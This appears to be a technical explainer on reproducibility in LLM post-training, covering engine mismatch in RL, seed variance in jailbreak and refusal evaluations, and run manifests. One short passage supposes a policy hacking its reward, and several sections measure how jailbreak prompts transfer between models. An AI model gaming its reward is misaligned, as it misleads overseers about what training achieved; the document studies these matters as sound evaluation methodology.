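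Routing replay is meant to fix this by recording which experts the sampling engine chose and making the training engine use the same ones, which requires storing the choices for every token and layer. Replay may not remove the whole difference. Yu and colleagues found that even where the engines chose the same experts at every layer, 4.5% of the log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5. Some of that could come from different expert choices earlier in the text, which replay would also remove, but they didn't test replay and couldn't tell how much came from those earlier choices.

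When expert scores are nearly tied, FP16 makes the sampling and training engines less likely to select different experts, but it can't rule out a mismatch. If the engines match exactly, they always select the same experts because their scores are identical.

### Does the mismatch grow during training?

The papers disagree most about whether the mismatch is a fixed property of the two engines or gets worse because of training. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it grew along with gradient noise, and that accuracy collapsed at about the same time, around step 300. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the mismatch stayed low. They suspect that later training moves the weights into a region where small rounding errors have larger effects, but leave the question open.

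They lower the learning rate when training is likely to become unstable. The warning sign is a sudden increase in response length, which rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The program later starts halving the learning rate at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its original value. This kept both of their models stable without any change to the engines.

Li and colleagues instead divide the difference between the engines into two parts. One is the numerical difference that exists even when both engines have the same weights. The other is policy lag, which appears when the sampling engine still has old weights after the training engine has updated its own. In their runs, the numerical part stayed at about 0.02 per token, while the lag grew about a hundredfold.

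The two parts of the mismatch needed different corrections. The tests trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and reached 46.5% accuracy with no mismatch. Score centering, the correction for the numerical part, subtracts the average push that the sampling engine's probabilities would give the policy regardless of which token was better. With an 8-bit sampling engine, it also reached 46.5%. With old weights, score centering alone reached 12.2%, and combining it with importance weighting reached 32.0%.

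Importance weighting stops working when the lag becomes too large. On Qwen3-1.7B, it began to fail at step 11, when the importance weights had become so uneven that a batch carried less than half its normal information. Li and colleagues therefore copy the current model weights to the sampling engine at that point. Their combined method ended at 51.9% accuracy, close to the 57.6% of training with no mismatch, while importance weighting alone ended at 0.5%. The test was severe because, without this copying, the sampling engine would have kept its initial model weights for the entire run.

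Run length may explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues stopped after 40 steps to study policies that hadn't collapsed, long before the problems around step 300. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. A numerical difference that stays nearly constant at first and then grows would fit all three studies.

VeXact shows that a run can remain stable at the same learning rate without the mismatch between the sampling and training engines. The collapses in that experiment therefore required the mismatch, even if training also made the mismatch worse.

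### Comparing algorithms in alignment research

Suppose a group reports that PPO makes a model unstable and GRPO doesn't. If the group used vLLM and FSDP for PPO but SGLang and Megatron for GRPO, the engines could explain the result. In one case, the same algorithm's peaks in verl and Oat differed by 11 points, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the different underlying training software.

Using the same pair of engines for both algorithms is the minimum, but a mismatch between the engines can still skew the comparison because some algorithms tolerate it better than others. The algorithms that Qi and colleagues tested ranged from early collapse to stable training in bf16, but were almost indistinguishable in FP16. A ranking from bf16 runs may therefore measure which algorithm copes best with rounding errors. That is useful for choosing software, but it is weak evidence of how the algorithms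 affect a model's values or honesty.

A control run with matched engines can separate the two explanations. If the algorithms still differ without the mismatch, the engines didn't cause the difference. Both versions need several seeds, because a single collapse could be due to chance (the next section covers the spread between seeds). If exact matching is too slow or doesn't support the model, repeating the comparison in FP16 takes less compute but is a weaker test.

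The same control is useful when a policy seems to be hacking its reward, though there is less evidence for this use. Reward hacking raises the training reward, whereas the reward fell in the collapses above. A mismatch could conceivably push a policy towards strange text that a learned reward model scores too highly. The experiments above couldn't show this because their rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, mostly to mathematics problems, and strange text is less likely to pass such checks.

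The mismatch could be a smaller problem in RLHF with a learned reward model, because responses are often shorter and the KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. But the penalty can also make the problem larger. If a program takes the policy's log-probability from the sampling engine and the SFT model's from the training engine, the disagreement between the engines becomes part of the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.05, an error of 0.45 in a response's log-probability changes its reward by about 0.02. That is small, but the reward model's scores for two similar responses may also differ only slightly.

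### Why DPO avoids the problem

DPO doesn't sample during training, and the same engine normally calculates the probabilities for both the policy and the SFT model. A mismatch can arise only at evaluation, when the model's probabilities may differ slightly from those it had in training.

A group can accidentally reintroduce the mismatch by using vLLM to precompute the SFT model's log-probabilities to save time. The two models would then seem to differ before training begins. The group can detect this from the loss before the first update, which should be 0.69 for every pair.

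## Measuring how much safety results change between seeds

Changing the seed produces a different model even when the engines match and the software is fixed. If one training method seems to make models refuse more harmful requests than another, the difference could come from the methods or from the seeds. Researchers need repeated runs with different seeds to tell which.

Chang and colleagues repeated training with different seeds on an unusually large scale. They used 25 of DataDecide's pretraining datasets, or data recipes, which differ in their sources and in how DataDecide filtered and mixed the text. For each recipe, DataDecide had released three 1-billion-parameter base models with different pretraining seeds. The team ran the same SFT and DPO on each of these 75 base models with two post-training seeds, then measured which jailbreak prompts worked on each of the 150 resulting models.

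### From refusals to a correlation

Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. WildGuard, a judge model, decided which answers were refusals. If a model refused a prompt in 6 of its 20 answers, its non-refusal rate on that prompt was 70%. (The team left out incoherent answers.)

Each model therefore has a list of 3,212 rates, and the correlation between two lists shows whether the same prompts tend to work on both models. It doesn't show whether one model is safer overall, because the correlation would still be 1 if one model's rate were 10 points higher on every prompt.

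Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. For a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 points, so a model's list wouldn't correlate perfectly even with a second list from the same model. The team corrects for this by dividing the raw correlation $r$ by the two models' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

The reliability $\rho$ is the expected correlation between a model's list and another list made from 20 new answers. To estimate it, the team correlates the rates from the odd-numbered answers with those from the even-numbered ones. If these halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full list is $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.90 between halves gives a reliability of about 0.95. In one set of twelve models, those that differed only in their post-training seed had a raw correlation of 0.930. Their reliabilities were about 0.945,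 which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

### What each kind of rerun changed

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sharding setting for SFT | 0.9999 | Main recipe |
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | All 25 recipes |
| Pretraining run, repeated from the same seed | 0.844 | Main recipe |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | All 25 recipes |
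| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 | All 25 recipes |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from changing the pretraining seed, which lowers it by 0.173. Changing the data recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

The third row shows that the seed number itself matters little. On the main recipe, the correlation was 0.985 with a new post-training seed and 0.814 with a new pretraining seed. Repeating pretraining from the old seed gave 0.844, which recovers only about 18% of the difference. This fits with how far apart the weights of same-seed pretraining runs ended up. The team also trained models that shared only their starting weights or only their data order with another run, and neither kind of sharing measurably raised the correlation. The 0.844 comes from two reruns of a single base model, and its confidence interval covers only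 variation in the choice of prompts, so other base models might give a somewhat different figure.

Part of the 0.811 correlation has little to do with how the models were related, because nearly all the models refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. For 1,212 of the prompts, the team could estimate the general strength of each jailbreak template and the general difficulty of each request, and subtract both. The difference in correlation between models that share a base model and models that share only a recipe then rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

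Most jailbreaks still transferred between models, though. The team took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. These prompts worked 99.4% as often on the second model as on the first when only the post-training seed differed, and 93.1% as often when the pretraining seed differed. A developer who finds a successful jailbreak on one model can therefore expect it to work almost as often on a model trained with a different seed.

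Rankings are less stable. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the best one on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Some of these changes are near-ties, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points, the order reversed 25.3% of the time with a new pretraining seed, compared with 2.2% with a new post-training seed. A paper that names the most effective attack after testing one model may therefore be reporting a result specific to that model's pretraining run.

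A model's pattern of failures is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Given a model with a new post-training seed, the team looked for the most similar list of failures and picked the correct pretraining run out of all 75 every time. With only 50 random prompts, this method still worked 98% of the time.

### How often a model fails

Many safety studies report only an average, such as the share of jailbreak prompts that a model doesn't refuse. The data recipe matters much more for this average than for which prompts succeed. Chang and colleagues divided the variance between models into three components:

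- Data recipe: 49%
- Base model within a recipe: 32%
- Post-training seed: 19%

These shares are imprecise. The 95% interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

About half the variance therefore comes from sources other than the recipe. Comparing one model from each of two recipes to see which recipe produces the safer model gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. This is close to the 25% expected if the recipe explains half the variance and everything is normally distributed. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 16% for three base models per recipe.

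A wrong choice between two recipes is most likely when they are nearly equal, which is also when it does the least harm.

### Small models and an imperfect judge

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, using about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours for each. On the main recipe, the effect of sharing a base model was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The effect could be smaller in much larger models, but three sizes on one recipe are too few to tell.

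All the models also went through the same SFT and DPO recipe. Replacing the safety examples in SFT with other public data on three base models hardly changed the effect (0.175 before, 0.178 after).

Errors by the judge, WildGuard, are a more serious problem. Two of the authors labelled 400 responses from across the 150 models and counted about 30% as non-refusals after weighting, while WildGuard counted 55%. WildGuard rarely missed a real non-refusal, but only 53% of those it reported were real. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate over all the models from 52.8% to 27.8%. A 5-point difference measured by WildGuard may therefore be less than 3 points by human labels.

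Errors of this kind could also raise the correlations. Two models from the same base model write similar answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check, the two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. With the human labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models with the same base than for models that shared only a recipe. With WildGuard's labels on the same responses, the difference was 0.203. The 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is real in these four models but its size is uncertain.

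### Changing only the DPO seed

Chang and colleagues also ran DPO three times from one SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, changing only the order of the preference pairs. They repeated one run with its original seed.

| Prompts | Refusal rate with each of three seeds | Largest difference | Difference when the seed stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench (harmless requests) | 37.3%, 29.7%, 30.9% | 7.6 points | 0.6 points |
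| WildJailbreak (mostly jailbreaks) | 52.9%, 46.6%, 48.1% | 6.3 points | 0.1 points |
| SORRY-Bench (unsafe requests) | 71.6%, 67.4%, 70.1% | 4.2 points | 0.5 points |

Across the seven prompt sets, the largest difference between seeds ranged from 2.8 to 7.6 points. If a paper reports a 5-point improvement in refusals from one DPO run per method, the order of the data could easily account for it.

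The two new seeds gave lower refusal rates than the first on all seven sets, including the harmless requests. The models trained with them seem less inclined to refuse in general. One unusual run can shift every benchmark in the same direction, so testing one model on seven benchmarks can't replace training seven models.

DPO can also enlarge a small difference from an earlier stage. The refusal rates of the team's SFT model and the Allen Institute's were within 0.8 points of each other on every prompt set. After DPO with the same seed, they were 4.2 points apart on WildJailbreak.

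### Larger and smaller spreads in other studies

Seeds also matter when the training data has nothing to do with safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models on harmless questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The training was supervised, so it involved no preference data, and it used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

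Across 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, the widest range between seeds was for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that 9-point range comes from sampling the answers at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests, sampling gives each score a standard error of at most 2 points, so the scores of five identical models would typically span less than 5 points. The observed range is larger than that, but it overstates the usual spread because it is the widest of the 20.

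Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in all cases, so the main conclusion held for every seed. The Llama models were also more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but this effect was smaller, and the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have found the opposite.

The widest spread between seeds comes from a measurement taken during DPO training. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 mathematics problems. They tracked the margin, the log-probability of the correct solution minus that of the incorrect one. After 1,000 steps, four seeds gave margins of 785, 2,219, 152 and 348. With IPO, a related method, the margins were between 4.9 and 7.1.

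The contrast comes from the two loss functions. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it does not pull different runs towards the same margin. The IPO loss penalises the squared distance from a target margin, which was 5 in this experiment.

A 14-fold difference in margins does not necessarily change what a model does. If the test is whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to the incorrect one, margins of 152 and 2,219 both pass. The best evidence here that seeds can matter very little comes from a separate experiment, in which Xu and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with DPO on general preference data, using five seeds, and tested how well the models followed instructions. The standard deviations between seeds were only 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 points.

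It doesn't extend to every preference method. On the same test, ORPO, which combines SFT and preference learning in one loss, had standard deviations of 1.7, 7.5 and 6.2 points.

### Why the spreads differ so much

The choice of measurement probably affects how much results appear to change between seeds more than anything else does. An average over hundreds of prompts hides changes that cancel out, so two models can have the same refusal rate but fail on different prompts. A score near its maximum also has little room to vary. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, every DPO run scored 100% on a set of easy mathematics problems, while the scores on harder ones had a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

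Batch size may be another cause. The margin experiment used 4 pairs per update, compared with 128 in the DPO runs of Chang and colleagues. If the pairs are independent, gradient noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so it is about 5.7 times larger with the smaller batch.

The variation between seeds also depends on how the seed changes the data. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, its only effect on the data was to reorder a fixed set of pairs. If the seed also selects which few hundred pairs a run trains on, results will vary with the selection as well as the order. Experiments need to measure that extra variation to support a claim about a type of training data rather than one particular file.

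The small spreads on instruction following came from models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the large shifts in refusals came from models with 1 billion. Larger models could be more consistent between seeds, but these studies also differ in their tests and training data, so they can't show that size is the reason.

### Reward models with different seeds

The reward models in the 2024 rebuild of OpenAI's summarisation work were almost equally accurate whatever the seed, but they may still have preferred different summaries. Two reward models that each choose correctly on 66.9% of the pairs could disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs to 66.2% of them, and accuracy alone can't narrow that range. This matters for RLHF because the policy learns to exploit the particular errors of the reward model it trains on, so two equally accurate reward models could produce policies with different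 faults.

An older result suggests that the fine-tuning seed could matter more for reward models than for DPO. According to Chang and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that BERT classifiers disagreed more after a new fine-tuning seed than after a new pretraining seed, the opposite of the pattern in jailbreaks. BERT is an earlier language model that researchers usually turn into a classifier by adding an output layer with random starting weights. Reward models also get such a layer, but DPO policies don't. These random weights might explain why the fine-tuning seed mattered more for BERT, and they might make reward models sensitive to it too. A group can test this sensitivity with little compute by training several reward models with different fine-tuning seeds and counting how often they choose different responses.

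To see how much the reward model affects the final result, the group can train three reward models and run PPO three times with each. If the nine policies fall into three clusters, one per reward model, the reward model is the main source of variation. Running nine PPO seeds with a single reward model would not show this.

### More prompts don't replace more runs

A large test set can make a result look more certain than it is. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The reward came from the dataset's labels, not from a learned model of preferences. They wanted to know whether the reasoning the model writes before a decision affects that decision.

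They therefore took the finished reasoning and either cut it off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler. If the content matters, cutting the reasoning should change fewer decisions than replacing it with filler. In the original model, cutting changed 27.7% of the decisions and filler changed 40.3%, a gap of 12.6 points. After training with a reward for correct decisions, the gap was 4.6 points with one seed and −7.0 points with another, where cutting changed more decisions than filler did.

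Both of those results were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.020 and 0.0015. A researcher with only the first run would have concluded that the trained model uses its reasoning, and one with only the second would have concluded the opposite. The p-values are not wrong, but they indicate only whether the same trained model would probably show the same effect on other conversations, not what another training run would do. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the test example, should be the unit of comparison.

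Suppose a model fails on half of a large population of prompts, and a researcher tests it once on each prompt in a random sample. Suppose also that results from training runs of the same kind have a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the figure Chang and colleagues give for a single model on the judge's scale.

| Test prompts | Standard error from the prompts | Standard error including the training run |
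|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |

Going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 barely improves the estimate of how the training recipe behaves. With unlimited prompts, the researcher would know exactly how one model behaves, but their estimate for the recipe would still be off by an average of 3.44 points.

### Where to add runs

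The best place for extra runs depends on where the variance comes from. If a study uses $b$ base models and gives each one $s$ post-training seeds, the standard error of the average is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{b} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{b\,s}}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between base models from the same recipe, and $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between post-training runs on the same base model. For a single model, the two add up to 3.44², or 11.8. On the judge's uncorrected rates, the base model explains 31% of the total variance and the post-training seed 18%. Splitting 11.8 in the ratio 31 to 18 gives about 7.5 for $\sigma_B^2$ and 4.3 for $\sigma_P^2$.

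| Base models | Post-training seeds for each | Models to train | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 points |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.99 points |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 2.83 points |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 points |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.79 points |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1.22 points |

Three base models with one post-training seed each give a smaller error than eight post-training seeds on one base model. This is because most of the error here comes from the base model, and extra post-training seeds can't remove that part.

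### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a group wants to find out whether two data recipes differ by 5 points in how often their models fail. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of runs in each arm of the comparison is:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. With $\sigma = 3.44$ and $\delta = 5$, the result is 7.4, so the group needs eight runs per arm. The formula applies when the group already knows $\sigma$. If it has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs and use a t-test, it needs nine.

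Each of these runs must start from a different base model. DataDecide offers only three per recipe at this size, so the group would have to pretrain at least five more for each recipe, at about 745 GPU-hours each. SFT, DPO and evaluation together took only about 32 GPU-hours per model.

Comparing two post-training methods takes much less compute because the group can pair the runs. It trains each base model with both methods and records the difference in scores. If a base model is unusually easy to jailbreak, both scores rise and the effect cancels out in the difference. The variance of each difference is therefore 2 × 4.3, or about 8.7. A paired t-test needs five pairs to detect a 5-point difference with the same power. The group can take the five base models from five different recipes, so it doesn't have to pretrain anything.

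This calculation assumes that a base model shifts both methods' results by the same amount. If one method works well on some base models and badly on others, the differences will vary more and the group will need more pairs of runs. The group can also train both methods on the same preference pairs in the same order. Reusing the seed number achieves this only if both programs produce the same order from it.

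A group that uses one base model for all its pairs can still learn which method works better on that model, but not whether the same method would work better on another.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. With unpaired runs and a standard deviation of 3.44 points, a 10-point difference needs about four runs per arm and a 2-point difference nearly fifty. Some effects are so large that seeds hardly matter. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers, varying the share that matched the majority view of Democrats rather than Republicans. Across eleven mixtures, from one extreme to the other, the model's agreement with the Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99%. No seed effect in the studies above is close to that large. Eleven mixtures also protect better than two against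 being misled by one unusual run, which would stand out from its neighbours.

The figure of 3.44 points is only a starting guess for other experiments, and it varies even within the study it comes from. On the main recipe, twelve models from three base models and four post-training seeds had average non-refusal rates between 46.3% and 51.2%. Given the variances above, the expected range is about twice as wide. A group can get a better estimate by training three or four models with its own baseline method before deciding how many runs to do. That few models give only a rough standard deviation, so the group should plan for more runs than this estimate implies. The baseline models can also serve as one arm of the final comparison.

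## Recording what a run needs: the attempt to rerun DataDecide

Changing a run's seed shows the effect of chance only if everything else stays the same, so the rest of the run's setup must be recorded. Chang and colleagues had difficulty recreating that setup when they tried to pretrain a DataDecide model again from its original seed. The Allen Institute had released each checkpoint with the settings needed to load the model, but not those used to train it.

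### Rebuilding the settings

The institute's pretraining code includes a script that generates settings for models of different sizes. Newer versions omit the 150-million and 1-billion-parameter sizes, so the team used the last commit that included them. The team took the script's arguments from the institute's training scripts and changed only the file paths, the run name and the options for remote saving and logging. The resulting settings gave runs of 38,157 and 69,369 steps, the same lengths as the released runs, which suggests that the settings were correct.

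The team still couldn't match the institute's GPU type, because it had H200s, and it couldn't find out the exact library versions inside the institute's software image.

The released runs include the weights at step 0, before any training, so the team could check its seeds against them. For each released run of the main recipe at these two sizes, one seed gave exactly the same starting weights in every tensor. The other seeds the team tried matched only the normalisation weights, which all start at 1.

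Matching starting weights don't confirm the order of the data, so the team checked the order using the fact that a language model has a lower loss on text it has just trained on. The team rebuilt the data order for each seed, took the 50 batches before step 1,250 and measured the released 150-million-parameter models' loss on them. The right seed's order gave a loss about 0.30 lower than any other. The institute could have made this test unnecessary by publishing one hash of the data order.

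### A tolerance tighter than the noise

Before training, the team registered a test for its first rerun of a 150-million-parameter model. At every evaluated step, the rerun's perplexity on each of eleven held-out sets of text had to be within 1% of the released run's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so 1% corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.01. The rerun failed the test. The largest difference was 4.7%, on one set at step 10,000, and one set still differed by 2.0% at the last step.

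To find out why, the team trained the same model again for 7,500 steps with the same seed, code and settings.

| Two runs of the 150-million-parameter model | Largest perplexity difference on any set, steps 1,250 to 7,500 | Distance between weights at step 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| First rerun and released run | 2.1% to 4.5%, depending on the step | 1.15 |
| First and second rerun | 2.6% to 15.6%, depending on the step | 1.12 |
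| First rerun and released runs with other seeds | Not reported | 1.41 |

The team's two reruns differed by at least 2.6% at every step compared, so neither would have passed the test against the other. The 1% limit was tighter than the ordinary difference between two runs. The comparison covers only one pair of runs and stops before step 10,000, but it removes the main reason to suspect a mistake in the settings.

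The team fell back on the 1% figure because the institute had not evaluated any released checkpoint twice, and the team had planned to use the spread between two such evaluations. A limit based on that spread would probably also have been too tight, because both evaluations would use the same weights and so the spread would not include variation from training.

For the 1-billion-parameter reruns, the team used a limit based on the released models. It calculated how far each rerun was from the average of the three released runs, in units of the usual variation between seeds:

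$$z = \frac{|x - \bar m|}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/3}}$$

Here $x$ is the rerun's result, $\bar m$ is the average of the three released runs and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, pooled over all 25 data recipes. The 1/3 allows for the uncertainty in an average of only three runs. A rerun passed if $z$ was at most 2. One rerun scored 56.82% on a set of ten benchmarks, against an average of 57.89% for the released runs. With $\sigma$ at 0.58 points, $z$ is 1.07 / (0.58 × 1.155), or 1.60. That was the largest value among the four reruns, and all four passed on both the benchmarks and the held-out loss.

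At this size, the held-out loss had a standard deviation of 0.0125 between seeds, more than the 0.01 allowed in the first test. With the wider limit, a mistake that raised the loss by 0.02 could easily pass. A tolerance on the final loss is therefore a weak test for small errors, and the exact checks on the starting weights and data order are much better at finding them.

The team had registered a plan to stop and diagnose the problem before training any larger model. It ran a diagnosis, but two of its three reasons for continuing came from that diagnosis, and it had not decided in advance what would count as an acceptable explanation. A group can avoid this situation by running its own baseline several times before it sets the tolerance.

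### The right recipe on the wrong weights

Chang and colleagues had more information when they checked their SFT and DPO against the institute's own OLMo 2 1B models. The open-instruct code repository contains a guide with the training commands, which the team could run unchanged. But the institute hadn't published the commits it used, so the team compared its own version with the last commits before the institute's runs. It found that the scripts differed only in one import statement and one environment variable.

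For the first comparison, the team started from the base weights named on the model card. After DPO, its model's refusal rates were within 3 points of the institute's on all seven prompt sets. But the two models agreed less than expected on which prompts succeeded. The correlation was 0.811, compared with 0.933 between two of the team's own models with different seeds.

The team found the cause by comparing weights. After SFT, the distance between the team's weights and the institute's was 4,955, while changing the seed moved the weights by only 42.6. The institute had started from a different branch of the same model repository, which held a checkpoint from the second stage of pretraining. A group that compared only refusal rates would have reported a successful reproduction despite the different starting checkpoint.

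With the right branch, the distance after SFT fell to 15.6 and the correlation after DPO rose to 0.949. The refusal rate on WildJailbreak now differed by 5.2 points, which exceeded the registered limit of 3. The team's own two seeds differed by 5.6 points on the same measure, so the limit was again smaller than the noise.

This time the team began training models for the main study before finding the cause, although it had registered that a miss would stop the work. A follow-up ran DPO from the institute's own SFT model, with limits based on the spread between three DPO seeds. Every refusal rate came within 1.0 point of the institute's. That result supports the decision to go ahead, but the team didn't have it at the time.

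### A manifest for SFT, DPO and GRPO

A run manifest is a machine-readable record of everything that determined a run. The example below covers one experiment with three training stages. The SFT and DPO stages use the row counts, token limits and sharding settings from Chang and colleagues' DataDecide post-training, and the GRPO stage is invented.

```yaml
code:
  commit: fc7748ea              # use the full hash
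  uncommitted: changes.patch    # empty if none
environment:
  image: posttrain@sha256:<digest>
  driver: <version>
  gpus: {model: H200, nodes: 1, per_node: 8}
  variables: env.txt            # NCCL, cuBLAS, vLLM and others
base_model: {revision: <commit>, weights: sha256:<hash>}
text: {tokenizer: <commit>, chat_template: sha256:<hash>}
seeds:
  {sft_order: 1, dpo_order: 111, grpo_order: 211, rollouts: 311, evaluation: 411}
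sft:
  command: sft.sh
  config: sft.resolved.yaml     # written after start-up
  data: {revision: <commit>, rows: 866138, order: sha256:<hash>}
  limit: {tokens: 2048, rows_cut: 4.94%, rows_dropped: 1.42%}
  layout: {data_parallel: 8, per_gpu: 2, micro_steps: 8}
  sharding: ZeRO-1
  precision: {weights: bf16, gradients: bf16, optimizer: fp32}
  kernels: {attention: <name and version>, deterministic: false}
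  result: sha256:<hash>
dpo:                            # other fields as for sft
  data: {revision: <commit>, pairs: 378301, order: sha256:<hash>}
  limit: {tokens: 2048, pairs_cut: <share>}
  sharding: ZeRO-2
grpo:                           # other fields as for sft
  reward_model: {revision: <commit>, input: [prompt, response], tokens: 4096}
  engines: {sampling: vLLM <version>, training: FSDP <version>}
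  layout: {sampling_servers: 4, tensor_parallel: 1, training_gpus: 4}
  sampling: {temperature: 1.0, top_p: 1.0, per_prompt: 8, tokens: 512}
  rollouts: rollouts/
evaluation:
  prompts: sha256:<hash>
  sampling: {temperature: 1.0, top_p: 1.0, per_prompt: 20, tokens: 512}
  judge: {revision: <commit>, prompt: sha256:<hash>, label: refusal}
  outputs: [responses, verdicts]
checkpoints: {every: 200, contents: [weights, optimizer, generators, data_position]}
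attempts:
  - {stage: grpo, step: 212, end: node failure, action: resumed from 200}
  - {stage: grpo, step: 640, end: reward collapse, action: kept in results}
```

The `config` file has to come from the running program, because the file that the researcher wrote leaves out the defaults. In DataDecide's settings file, for example, the field for the data-order seed is empty, and the code uses the initialisation seed instead.

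The record of a run should include the token limit and the share of examples it affected. A limit of 2,048 tokens shortened 4.94% of the SFT examples and left another 1.42% with nothing to train on, so the program dropped that second group. With the institute's limit of 4,096, the shares were 1.97% and 0.50%. Recording these shares would also have exposed the 482-token cut in the study of misleading models. The list of inputs to the reward model serves the same purpose.

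The chat template needs its own hash, because a small change to it affects every example. DataDecide's tokenizer has no token for the beginning of a sequence, so Chang and colleagues started each training example with the end-of-text token, as the institute had done with its first OLMo models. The template's name alone wouldn't have recorded that choice.

The list of attempts includes failed runs because leaving them out can change a conclusion. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing response pairs for online DPO, where the policy writes new responses during training and a judge labels them. With one judge, choosing pairs at random lowered a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's average benchmark score by 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Choosing pairs by the model's uncertainty raised the score by 0.06 points, with a standard deviation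 of 0.36. The spread was large for random selection because the runs with some seeds collapsed. A group that discarded those runs as technical failures would have found little difference between the two methods.

### Keeping the seeds apart

One global seed is a poor record of a run because every random choice draws from the same sequence of random numbers. If a researcher adds an evaluation halfway through training, it uses up some of those numbers and changes the next shuffle of the data. The new run then trains on the data in a different order from the original, even with the same seed and training settings.

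Separate seeds also let a researcher change one thing at a time. Chang and colleagues needed the code's separate data-order seed to train two models, one that shared only its starting weights with another run and one that shared only its data order. One model had initialisation seed 6198 and data-order seed 4, and the other had initialisation seed 4 and data-order seed 6198.

| Seed | Random choices it fixes | Who uses the same value |
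|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | The reward model's new layer, or the small matrices that LoRA adds | All GPUs |
| Data order | The shuffle in each pass | All GPUs, which then take different parts |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network to switch off | Each data-parallel copy needs its own |
| Sampling | The tokens of each rollout | Each response needs its own |
| Evaluation | The tokens of each test response and the order in which a judge sees two answers | Each response or comparison needs its own |

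Which seeds matter depends on the method. Ordinary DPO without dropout needs only the data order, but Oh and colleagues trained with LoRA and generated new responses as they went, so their runs also depended on initialisation and sampling.

Many programs seed each process with the main seed plus its process number. With eight processes numbered from 0, main seed 1 produces the seeds 1 to 8 and main seed 2 produces 2 to 9. Seven of the eight random sequences then appear in both runs, although on different GPUs, so the runs aren't fully independent repeats. OpenAI's 2019 code avoided this overlap by leaving much wider gaps between the process seeds.

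A safer method calculates each seed from what it is for:

```python
import hashlib

def derive(main_seed, use, *position):
    text = "/".join(map(str, (main_seed, use, *position)))
    return int.from_bytes(hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).digest()[:6], "big")

derive(211, "order", epoch)
derive(311, "rollout", step, prompt_id, response_number)
derive(411, "evaluation", prompt_id, response_number)
```

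A rollout's seed now depends on the step, the prompt and the response number, so it stays the same if the group adds another sampling server. When tensor parallelism splits one model over several GPUs, they all use the same seed for a response, so they can sample the same next token. The seed determines the tokens only if the sampling engine is batch-invariant.

The function uses SHA-256 because Python's built-in `hash` normally gives a different result for the same text each time Python starts. Six bytes make repeated seeds unlikely even among a million rollouts. NumPy's older seeding function accepts only four bytes, so a program that uses it has to shorten the seed.

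### Checking the record with a short rerun

A manifest can look complete but omit something important, such as a cached dataset or an environment variable in the original researcher's user account. The best test is to have a colleague who didn't run the experiment repeat the first 20 steps from the manifest on a clean machine.

The colleague can compare the two runs in this order:

| What to compare | Where to look if it differs |
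|---|---|
| Hash of the starting weights | Model revision, conversion to another format, initialisation seed |
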